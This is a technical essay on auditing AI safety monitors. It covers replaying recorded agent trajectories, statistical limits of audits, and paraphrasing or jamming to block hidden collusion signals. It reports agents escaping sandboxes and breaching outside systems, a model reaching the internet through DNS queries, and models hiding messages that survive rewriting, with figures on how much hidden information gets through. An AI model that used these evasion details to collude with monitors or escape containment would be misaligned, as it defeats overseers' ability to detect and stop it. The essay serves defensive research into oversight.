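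Testers should also decide the size of an audit in advance, because ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if testers check the results repeatedly and stop once they seem clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recomputed a nominal 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same during the audit, which is a problem for companies that update their models often.

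### Many agents in one incident

A large incident seems to offer a way round the shortage of real attacks. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another in the Hugging Face incident and that about 700 took part in the attack. If a monitor flagged all 700, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 0.4%. (OpenAI's monitors were not running on that evaluation, so any such verdicts have to come from replaying the trajectories.)

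The rule assumes independent cases, but these were not independent, because the agents shared techniques and divided up the work. METR sampled 30 trajectories at random, and 9 included assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A monitor that recognised the attack in one trajectory would probably recognise it in most, and one that missed it might miss it in all of them.

Survey statisticians handle such clusters by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of the cluster and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts within it. With 700 agents and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the 700 trajectories count as about ten independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.4% to 26%. If the verdicts always agree, the incident counts as one case, and if the monitor flags it, we can conclude only that the miss rate is below 95%.

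Nobody knows the right value of ρ for attacks like these, and estimating it requires data from more than one incident, so the cautious choice is to count incidents. Clustering also distorts results in milder cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. They found a false difference between agents in 18.8% of runs when they treated the tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when they analysed the results by project.

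### Collected and synthesised errors

Testers would have less need to collect real trajectories if fabricated cases gave nearly the same results as naturally occurring ones. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their detector judges each action before the agent carries it out. Three people labelled every action, and unlike the detector, they also saw the screen after the action. An audit of a monitor would benefit from the same arrangement, because labels are more reliable when the labeller knows what happened next.

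The comparison covers errors that came from the agents themselves, leaving aside cases where malicious text on the screen misled them. Ning and colleagues collected 158 such actions by running agents on existing safety benchmarks. Because harmful errors were rare, they also synthesised some, in five steps:

1. They recorded an agent doing an ordinary task correctly.
2. A language model picked an unwanted side goal from 13 types, such as deleting a file, and a moment when the agent might plausibly have pursued it.
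3. An agent carried out the side goal as a separate task.
4. The researchers inserted its essential actions into the original recording and ran the whole sequence again, so that later screens reflected the damage.
5. They checked each result by hand.

In one synthesised case, an agent asked to extract the subtitles from a video does so and then deletes the video.

The detector caught 66.5% of the collected errors and 72.5% of the synthesised ones. Ning and colleagues conclude that the synthesised cases are not artificially easy. Their totals imply about 280 synthesised actions, so the six-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if every action is independent. The true gap could be zero, or the detector could catch synthesised errors at a rate as much as 15 points higher than collected ones.

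The two groups also contained different mixes of errors. About a sixth of the collected actions were harmful and the rest were irrelevant to the task, whereas about two-thirds of the synthesised ones were harmful. The detector caught 74% of harmful actions and 68% of irrelevant ones overall, so this difference alone could explain about half the gap.

This is modest evidence that careful fabrication can produce cases about as hard as naturally occurring ones, at least for honest mistakes on benchmark tasks. The collected cases did not come from a company's working logs, and the agents were not trying to hide anything. The comparison also doesn't bear on collusion, because a detector that isn't colluding with the agent has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

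### From one agent to another

Real attacks are scarce, so a tester may want to combine cases from several agents, or reuse a miss rate measured on last year's model. Ameur and colleagues show when this fails. A monitor's errors depend on the trajectories it reads, and different agents produce different trajectories. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks in short trajectories and 40% in long ones. If four-fifths of one agent's attacks are in short trajectories, the monitor flags 80% of that agent's attacks. If only one-fifth of another agent's attacks are in short trajectories, the same monitor flags 50% of them, even if its input doesn't identify the agent.

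Small differences matter even more when a tester uses old error rates to estimate how often a new agent attacks. The usual correction is

estimated attack rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose the monitor had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% on the old agent. The new agent never attacks, but its harmless work looks slightly odder, so the monitor flags 1.1% of it. The formula then gives an attack rate of 0.1 / 79, or about one trajectory in 790, even though the true rate is zero. This false estimate is far higher than the true rate in the example with 40 attacks in about 2 million trajectories, which was about one in 50,000.

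Ameur and colleagues tested this kind of correction on four partly simulated agents, with an AI judge that graded whether each agent had completed its tasks. Even with the exact average error rates, the corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. A correction that accounts for trajectory type does better if testers have enough labelled examples of each type, but it still assumes that the judge grades similar trajectories alike whichever agent produced them. A colluding monitor violates that assumption, since it may flag 80% of an older model's attacks but clear the same attacks when they come from a copy of itself.

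Auditing with known probabilities avoids the assumption. The tester decides in advance how likely people are to read each of the new agent's trajectories, and gives each one they read a weight of one divided by that probability. An attack found in a group where people read one trajectory in ten therefore counts as ten attacks. Ameur and colleagues use a refinement in which a model first predicts the probability m that a trajectory is an attack. For a trajectory that people read with probability φ and label y (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

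m + (y − m) / φ.

For a trajectory that nobody reads, the estimate is the prediction, m. Averaged over the random draw, each estimate equals the true label, however bad the prediction was. In simulations, this method kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

A tester worried about collusion can still use an untrusted model to supply the predictions. The model could make the estimate noisier by giving low scores to attacks by a model it is colluding with, but it could not shift the average, provided that the tester set each trajectory's probability of being read beforehand and drew the sample independently. Every trajectory must also have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody reads. The same weights can combine a heavily audited high-risk group with a lightly audited remainder. One miss from the remainder may then count as thousands, so the estimate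 can be unbiased and still too noisy to use. Ameur and colleagues' audits worked well with labels for about a tenth of the cases, but they were measuring task success, which is common. An error of two percentage points is small for a success rate, but it is 1,000 times as large as an attack rate of one in 50,000.

Random selection does not improve the quality of the labels. If the reviewers cannot recognise a particular kind of attack, they will label it harmless wherever it appears in the sample, and the weights will multiply these errors along with the correct labels.

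## Replaying real trajectories through the monitor

A labelled set shows how a monitor performed only where that monitor was running. For instance, OpenAI has no live verdicts from the Hugging Face incident, and verdicts from last spring's monitor may reveal little about today's version. Testers can fill these gaps by replay, running the current monitor on recorded trajectories from real use. Any attacks in these trajectories are real, so testers don't have to invent them. But a colluding monitor has little reason to cover for the agent if it works out that the attack is already over.

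### How to run a replay

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the monitor. Fix the model version, its instructions, the threshold for a flag and any later filters before anyone tries the system on the incident.
2. Restore the context the monitor would have had live. Feed it the trajectory in portions, each ending where a live check would have ended, with only the records that existed at that moment.
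3. Hide the known outcome. Remove labels, investigators' notes and telling file names, and mix the attack with harmless trajectories from the same period.
4. Run each case several times, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input.
5. Score detection (how often the monitor flags the attack), delay (the time from the first unauthorised act until a person receives an alert) and consistency (how far repeated runs agree).

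Restoring the context probably takes the most work. A monitor that receives the whole trajectory at once can see the damage at the end before it judges the beginning. Later stages of a monitoring system need old records too. OpenAI starts with activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the agent's internal activity. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that reviewer flags something, an investigating model can read the agent's whole history and run code, and for sensitive work a further stage compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts anyone. In a replay, the history has to stop at the replayed moment, and the logs have to come from that day.

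The measured delay depends on how often the monitor checks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI checks its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. It is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. A replay that checked every five minutes would show a shorter delay than the live system could achieve.

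Running the monitor several times on each attack shows whether a second check would help. Suppose two monitors each flag half of all attacks. One flags any given attack in half of its runs, while the other always flags the same half of the attacks. A second check raises the first monitor's sensitivity to 75% but leaves the other's at 50%. A single run per attack can't distinguish them. However, twenty runs on one incident show only how the monitor handles that incident, so they don't count as twenty attacks.

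Replaying harmless trajectories measures false alarms. A monitor that sends an alert every ten minutes will also send one within half an hour of a real attack, so replaying only the attack would make it look excellent.

### Fixed records and regenerated responses

People use "replay" for two different tests. In the procedure above, the agent's trajectory is fixed and only the monitor's verdict is new. In the other test, the tester cuts off a recorded conversation at some point and has a different model write the next response. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how a new model will behave after release.

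A fixed record keeps its label because the actions in it don't change. If a new model regenerates a response, that response needs a new label, and the model may not misbehave at all. Regeneration shows how an agent would act in a familiar situation, but it measures a monitor's sensitivity only if someone independently labels the new responses and runs the monitor on them.

Replay is limited because the agent cannot react to the monitor. If the monitor had been running live and raised an early alert, staff might have stopped the agent, or the agent might have tried something else. The record after the first alert is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened, so testers should measure the delay to that alert instead of counting later ones as further successes.

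### The Hugging Face incident, replayed

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents among the company's checks on its monitoring, along with simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the system). One of the recorded incidents was the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

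The replay is useful evidence that the current system can recognise this attack early enough for intervention to make a difference. A failure would have revealed a serious fault, and developers that rebuild their monitoring after an incident should run this test. But OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, with no published independent validation, and had expanded its monitoring because of the same incident.

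Engineers who know how an attack unfolded can hardly avoid designing the monitor around it. They may add an instruction about sandbox escapes, or keep adjusting a threshold until the alert arrives early enough. As an illustration, if they try ten versions of a monitor, each with an independent 20% chance of catching the incident, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. They then keep a version that caught it, although that version may be no better than the others on the next attack. The OpenAI result is most informative if the company froze the system before first replaying the incident, and much less so if it replayed the incident repeatedly while making changes.

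Even if the monitor had been perfectly frozen, it would have passed a test on only one incident. By the earlier arithmetic, that rules out only a miss rate above 95%, however many agents took part in the incident.

The replay also doesn't test how people respond to the alert. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the activity well before the models could reach external services. That may be right, but staff received a security alert on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. To test the human response, a developer would have to send the replayed alert to people on duty who don't know it is a replay.

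A live case in September gives better evidence on this point. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nobody could have adjusted the monitor to this incident beforehand, and the monitor read the trajectory while the agent was still running.

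The September flag may also be some evidence against collusion. According to NDTV Profit, frontier training runs skip the activation probes and go straight to the model reviewer. If that arrangement was already in place, an AI model could have cleared the trajectory but didn't. The evidence is weaker if the model expected network logs to expose the escape anyway. One caught attack also doesn't show how many others the monitors cleared.

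Anthropic has searched old records on a far larger scale. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth case turned up in August among transcripts with internet access that the scan had left out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

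Finding all four incidents again is a sensible check that the search worked. If the four were independent, this result would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 53%. But all four came from evaluations the same partner had built, with internet access left open by mistake. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the wider search. The conclusion that there were no other severe cases therefore rests partly on Claude's ability and willingness to recognise misconduct by other Claude models in less familiar settings.

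### Forecasting an agent's behaviour from old conversations

There is more data on regenerated responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models. The researchers picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message and had a newer model write the reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

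In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right for 7. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. However, it was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, most clearly in those that had changed a lot.

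The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recent conversations, so that the model and the conversations matched real use and only the technical environment differed. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT users. A tester who runs a monitor on a separate research setup could introduce the same kind of error without noticing.

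The study also shows why testers should freeze a system early. The researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, and registered revised ones on April 20, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts went from 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047. A p-value is the chance of an advantage at least that large if the simulation were really no better. Each change was defensible, but together they moved the p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold and then almost back up to it. The researchers acknowledge that the final figure should not count as confirmation. A company replaying one famous incident has far more freedom to make such changes, unless it registers its monitor and scoring rule in advance.

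Replaying old conversations largely misses rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations may also contain no opportunity for a new model to misuse a new ability. Replaying known incidents avoids the problem of rarity because every case contains an attack, but it can't show how often attacks happen.

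### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A replay is useful against collusion only if the monitor can mistake it for live work. In a closely related test, Williams and colleagues gave complete trajectories produced by GPT-5.2 to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the reasoning in the original trajectories for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about oversight.

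| | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The contrast in the first row is very large for both private and public evaluations. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Conversations that begin with real users mostly lack these cues.

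Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers took roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of the company's coding agent, Codex, and had another model simulate the tools' responses. A discriminator model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each trajectory and labeled one as real. At first, it labeled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

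A rate of 49.5% means that one discriminator could no longer tell the difference, but a stronger model might. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the study, warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation and influence the model, and that models are getting better at spotting them. OpenAI also found that models that often reason about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can make an honest model look worse, so a poor replay result isn't necessarily a lower bound on live performance.

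Williams and colleagues studied the contexts in which agents work. They didn't test monitors reading replays, so applying their results to monitors is an inference that calls for caution. Their detector judged whether the agent was in an evaluation, but a colluding monitor needs to know whether its own verdict will have consequences, and these questions can have different answers. The Hugging Face attack happened inside an evaluation, so a detector could correctly call the trajectories a test even though a live monitor would have been reading a real attack. A trajectory from ordinary work can also look entirely real to a monitor reading a replay of it a month later.

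The 5% figure also comes from ChatGPT conversations, nearly all harmless. In *EvalDetectBench*, models often mistook real coding transcripts for evaluations, and a trajectory containing an attack might look even more like one. The detector in the OpenAI study also had nothing to gain from a correct answer, while a colluding monitor would have a strong reason to look for small signs of a test.

The result depends heavily on how often a colluding monitor takes replays for live. Suppose again that the probability of collusion is 20%, and that a colluding monitor clears every attack it takes for live and flags the rest, while an honest one flags every attack. If the colluding monitor takes 95% of replays for live, a single flag lowers the probability of collusion to about 1%. If it takes only 5% of them for live, a flag lowers it to only 19%. The study gives some reason to hope for a rate near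 95% where the replay closely matches the live input, but nobody has measured the rate for a monitor.

### What a colluding monitor could work out

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether monitors recognize an incident from their training data, detect that its date has passed, or become less likely to protect an agent that has finished its work. All three are plausible, given the text the models process and their capabilities.

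The Hugging Face incident is a badly contaminated test case. OpenAI published its detailed technical report in August, two months before it announced the replay. Any monitor trained on later public text may have learned how the agents escaped and what happened next. A colluding monitor that recognised the incident would gain nothing by clearing an attack whose outcome is already public. Contamination also makes an honest monitor look better than it is, because it may flag the trajectory after recognising the names and events, without understanding why the agent's behaviour was dangerous.

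An incident that is unfamiliar to the monitor can still look old if its timestamps conflict with the date in the monitor's instructions, or if the developer has since replaced the model used as the agent. A tester could change the dates, but a long trajectory contains so many of them, in file histories, software versions and security certificates, that a partial edit might leave contradictions more revealing than the original dates.

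Even a monitor that is certain the attack was real may behave differently in a replay because the attack is over. Clearing a live attack can help it succeed, but clearing a finished one helps nobody, unless the monitor wants to hide a weakness that other agents could still use. Clearing it may also expose the monitor if testers know the trajectory contains an attack. A monitor that clears its own model family's misconduct out of habit, without considering the consequences, should do the same in a replay. Replay is therefore a reasonable test for habitual favouritism but a poor one for monitors that weigh the consequences.

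### Partial remedies

The simplest defence against contamination is to use cases that nobody has published. A developer can reserve some incidents and near misses for testing, and keep them out of training data and away from the engineers who build the monitor, which also deals with hindsight. This doesn't hide the age of the record, and it makes the evidence hard for outsiders to check. A company might delay publication until it has frozen the monitor and run the replay, but it can't reasonably keep every case secret for years, because other developers need to learn from serious incidents.

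Outside testers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But a monitor may well have trained on such a collection, and ordinary conversations contain few known attacks.

Prompt replay removes most of the clues about timing. If the monitor was running during the original attack, testers can store the exact prompt it received, including its instructions and the agent's trajectory, and send the same text to the same version of the model. A model with no memory, clock or outside tools then cannot tell that time has passed. It is as likely to flag the attack in the replay as it was live, provided the software runs the model in the same way. Repeated runs therefore measure how reliably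 that monitor would have flagged that attack, even if it colludes. For example, if the monitor flagged the attack live but flags it in only three of ten replays, the developer was lucky that it was caught.

The method requires a monitor that was already running, so it can't be used for the Hugging Face incident. It also works only with the same version of the model, because a newer one may have learned about the incident or may recognise the old agent as obsolete. If the monitor clears the attack every time, the replay confirms the miss but doesn't show whether incompetence or collusion caused it.

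Sending recorded trajectories through the same pipeline as live traffic is the best option for a new monitor. Testers place them in the ordinary queue, with the same formatting, filters and checking schedule, and keep the list of replays where the monitor can't read it. This avoids the kind of mismatch that Williams and colleagues suspect caused their worst forecast. It also tests the later filters and, if a coordinator is ready to call off the response, the people who receive the alerts. An investigating model is harder to deceive than the first reviewer, because it may look for the agent in current network logs and find no trace of it. To prevent this, testers would have to supply old or simulated logs, which bring back the problem of inconsistent tool responses.

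None of these remedies can supply a signal that the original agent never sent. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack left no hidden signal because no monitor was running, a monitor that colludes only when it detects one would flag the attack in every replay. A trajectory from an agent that expected a monitor is more useful. If it contains a signal, an exact replay preserves it, and testers can then change the wording and see whether the verdict changes.

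## Paraphrasing and signal jamming

If collusion depends on a hidden mark in the agent's output, developers can interfere with the mark before the monitor reads the trajectory. Paraphrasing means rewriting the agent's output in different words with the same meaning. Signal jamming means adding random variation, for example by choosing at random among several equally good rewrites. Both limit the information the agent can pass to the monitor beyond what its actions reveal.

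A developer who rewrites every trajectory before the monitor sees it may stop the monitor from colluding, but won't find out whether it would have. Good results on rewritten text reflect both the monitor and the rewriter, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor would behave on the original text. A tester can learn something about the monitor itself by comparing its verdicts on the original and rewritten text, but that comparison is easy to misread.

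### How much noise is enough

Suppose an agent's output has many places where it could leave a mark with one of two values, and jamming flips each mark independently with probability p. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much each mark can still tell the monitor. This limit is called the channel capacity:

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the flips introduce, and one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. At p = 0.4, H(p) is about 0.971, so each mark carries at most 0.029 bits. Jamming at that rate removes 97% of the capacity, but 1,000 marks can still carry up to about 29 bits, and a simple agreement to clear a case needs about one.

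| Chance p that a mark flips | Capacity per mark (bits) | Capacity of 1,000 marks (bits) | Marks needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 531 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 119 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 29 | 35 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 7 | about 140 |
| 0.49 | 0.00029 | 0.3 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The danger therefore grows with the length of the output. Noise that overwhelms a single mark averages out over thousands of marks, and a long coding session may have room for that many. A developer can reduce the capacity by dividing the output among separate instances of the monitor that share no memory. The portions would have to be very short, though, because even 100 marks can carry 2.9 bits at p = 0.4. With such short portions, an honest monitor may miss an attack that looks harmless in each one.

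One bit isn't a safe threshold either, because a monitor can act on an unreliable signal. At p = 0.4, a single mark still arrives intact 60% of the time, so a monitor that relied on it would clear 60% of attacks carrying the mark, compared with 40% of attacks carrying the opposite mark.

The formula also assumes that jamming affects every mark equally. Suppose it completely randomises 80% of the marks and leaves the other 20% alone. The average flip rate is still 40%, but a monitor that knows which marks survive can get 200 bits from 1,000 marks, rather than the 29 bits the formula predicts. This is a realistic worry for agent trajectories, because they contain commands, file paths and error messages that a rewriter has to copy exactly. Reporting only the average flip rate could therefore make a leaky system look well protected.

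### What paraphrasing removed in experiments

The early research was about a similar problem, models that hide their own reasoning from human readers. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built programs that hid random messages in the answers of GPT-4 and other models. They had GPT-3.5, a weaker model, rewrite the answers, then tried to recover the messages. They made the hiding programs as strong as they could so that the results would overstate what a model of that time could do unaided. Rewriting almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

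The rewritten answers to mathematics questions were nearly as good as the originals. On open-ended instructions, rewriting reduced performance by 8%, measured by how often a judge preferred the answer to a reference answer.

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That is plausible for reasoning, which needs many bits, but it is much less reassuring for collusion. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte trajectory could carry 300 bits, although the monitor may need only one. Roger and Greenblatt also warned that their method could underestimate more advanced models, and that rewriting may reduce quality more as the gap widens between the strongest model in use and the strongest one developers can trust to do the rewriting.

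Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) looked for hidden content in the scratchpad, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers took 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite them. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the rewrites. The two copies scored almost the same on a standard set of mathematics problems, so the exact wording of the scratchpads apparently carried little information that helped the model solve them.

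The researchers also tried cruder jamming on a weaker base model by randomly deleting words from the training text. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop was about the same whether the text was original or already rewritten, which suggests that the model simply had trouble learning from broken sentences.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) criticise this method in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.) They report that Anthropic has since used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and that no other frontier developer has publicly reported a check of this kind. They object that equal scores could mean either that the scratchpads contained nothing hidden or that the hidden content survived the rewriting.

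To find out how much hidden information survives paraphrasing, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, hiding one fact about the applicant in each summary, and then to make a loan decision from the summary alone. The hidden fact determined the right decision, and the financial details without it allowed only about 70% accuracy. The researchers tried hiding the fact in six ways, two using the summary's formatting, two its wording and two its meaning. An AI model then rewrote the summaries either mildly or aggressively. The table gives the accuracy of the loan decisions.

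| Where the fact was concealed | No rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96% and 100% | 74% and 61% |
| Wording | 100% | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Mild rewriting, with instructions adapted from Anthropic's, defeated only one of the six methods. Aggressive rewriting worked much better against signals in formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the method. Neither had much effect on signals in the meaning, and no faithful rewriter could, because it must preserve the meaning.

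These results come from simple signals that the researchers chose and trained into the model, and the rewriter was the same base model that had produced the summaries. They show that paraphrasing can fail badly, but not how often it would fail against signals an agent devised itself. There is some evidence on that question. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that rewriting messages between frontier agents cut the rate at which the receiver recovered their hidden content from 98.8% to 45%. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) notes that none of the hiding methods it reviews has a principled guarantee of surviving active interference. Paraphrasing may therefore disrupt a signal, but a defender can't assume that the signal is gone.

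### Making hidden content readable

A rewriter can also expose a signal instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues measure hidden content by what they call the steganographic gap. They give the same text to a receiver that knows the code and to a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't, and measure how much the text improves each one's accuracy on a task:

gap = receiver's improvement − trusted reader's improvement.

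In one experiment, a model had learned to reason in a private code about a sequence of coin flips. The reasoning helped the model a great deal, but a trusted reader missed 92% of the usable information in it. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning, rewarding it for narrowing this gap and penalising it whenever the first model's answer changed. The rewriter nearly closed the gap by putting the hidden content into plain language. A rewriter trained without the reward for narrowing the gap didn't come close to closing it.

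This would suit a monitoring system well, because a hidden message between an agent and its monitor is evidence of misconduct and a reviewer would want to read it. But the training needs a receiver that is known to be able to decode the messages. A tester doesn't know whether the monitor has this ability, and a colluding monitor could hide it by performing no better than the trusted reader. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the receiver would have to match the performance of a reader whose ability it may not know.

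### Choosing a rewriter

An untrusted rewriter can make the system worse. If it colludes with the agent, it can preserve the agent's signal or add its own. It can also tone down the evidence of an attack before the monitor reads it, so even an honest monitor will clear the trajectory. The problem would then have moved from the monitor to the rewriter, where it is harder to detect.

Roger and Greenblatt recommend paraphrasing with a weaker model, which cannot read the hidden content and so cannot keep it on purpose. They argue that rewriting an answer is often easier than producing it. Their results on mathematics support this, since GPT-3.5's rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's answers. It is less clear that a weak model could rewrite a current agent's work. Roger and Greenblatt expected code to be difficult, because a rewriter may not understand a program well enough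 to know which changes are safe. For code, a developer could start with ordinary formatting software, which can standardise layout and has no aims of its own, although it leaves most of the program as the agent wrote it.

A rewriter from a different model family is probably also safer. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 wrote its reasoning in a cipher, and trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 extracted more information from the text than readers based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models of the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that the newer models may have stricter safeguards.

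Developers should also train the agent without the rewriter. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that an agent trained with a rewriter might learn signals that survive rewriting, and cites an experiment in which two models trained against a rewriter still managed to communicate. It suggests that a developer who trains with one rewriter could deploy a very different one, in the hope that signals adapted to the first won't survive the second.

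How much to rewrite depends on how likely the developer thinks collusion by message is. Suppose an honest monitor flags 80% of attacks, and aggressive rewriting destroys the evidence in 16% of them, so that the monitor flags only 67%. Suppose also that a colluding monitor would clear every attack that came with a signal, and that rewriting would block every signal. Rewriting then raises the expected share of attacks flagged only if the probability of this kind of collusion is above 16%. If rewriting blocked only half the signals, the probability would have to be above 28%.

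A developer can avoid this trade-off by running the monitor separately on the original trajectory and on the rewrite, and sending the trajectory to review if either run flags it. The original still contains any evidence lost in the rewrite, and the run on the rewrite may flag an attack that the other run cleared because of a signal. The second run takes more compute, and using both runs produces more false alarms.

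### Checking that the evidence survives

The agent's original code has already run by the time an offline monitor reads the trajectory, so a faulty rewrite won't break anything in use. But a monitor that reads a faulty rewrite is judging a program that the agent didn't write. The tester can check a rewriter in four steps:

1. Run the original and rewritten code on the same inputs, in an isolated environment, and compare the results.
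2. List the facts that a reviewer would need, such as each command, the file or account it affected and the permission the agent used, and confirm that all of them appear in the rewrite.
3. Compare the lengths. Anthropic set aside any scratchpad whose rewrite was more than 25% shorter or longer than the original, which happened about 10% of the time.
4. Rewrite a set of trajectories that contain known attacks, mix them with harmless ones, and have people judge which of the rewrites show misconduct.

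The first step alone is not enough, because if the agent has planted a fault that appears only with one unusual input, both versions will pass ordinary tests even if the rewriter has hidden the suspicious lines. The third step has to work differently in monitoring than in Anthropic's experiment, where the researchers could discard text that was hard to rewrite well. An agent could produce such text to avoid scrutiny, so the tester should send those trajectories to a person instead of discarding them.

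Synthetic attacks are suitable for the fourth step, although they are weak evidence about a monitor. This step tests whether a trusted rewriter keeps the evidence of misconduct, and there is no reason to expect such a rewriter to deliberately treat a fabricated attack differently from a real one. By the earlier 3/n rule, if people still recognise the misconduct in all 100 rewritten attacks, the tester can be 95% confident that the rewriter makes it unrecognisable in fewer than about 3% of attacks of that kind.

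### Comparing verdicts before and after rewriting

The tester starts with a set of logged trajectories that includes both flagged and cleared ones. The tester runs the monitor on each original and its paraphrase, using the same instructions and flagging threshold, and counts how many verdicts change from flagged to cleared and how many change from cleared to flagged.

| | Flags the rewrite | Clears the rewrite | Total |
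|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the original | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Clears the original | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the verdicts that changed. If rewriting had no systematic effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and the tester would expect about 20 each way. The actual counts were 30 and 10. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

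(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so rewriting almost certainly made this monitor stricter. With the two-instance arrangement, a developer would send 60 of the same trajectories to review instead of 30.

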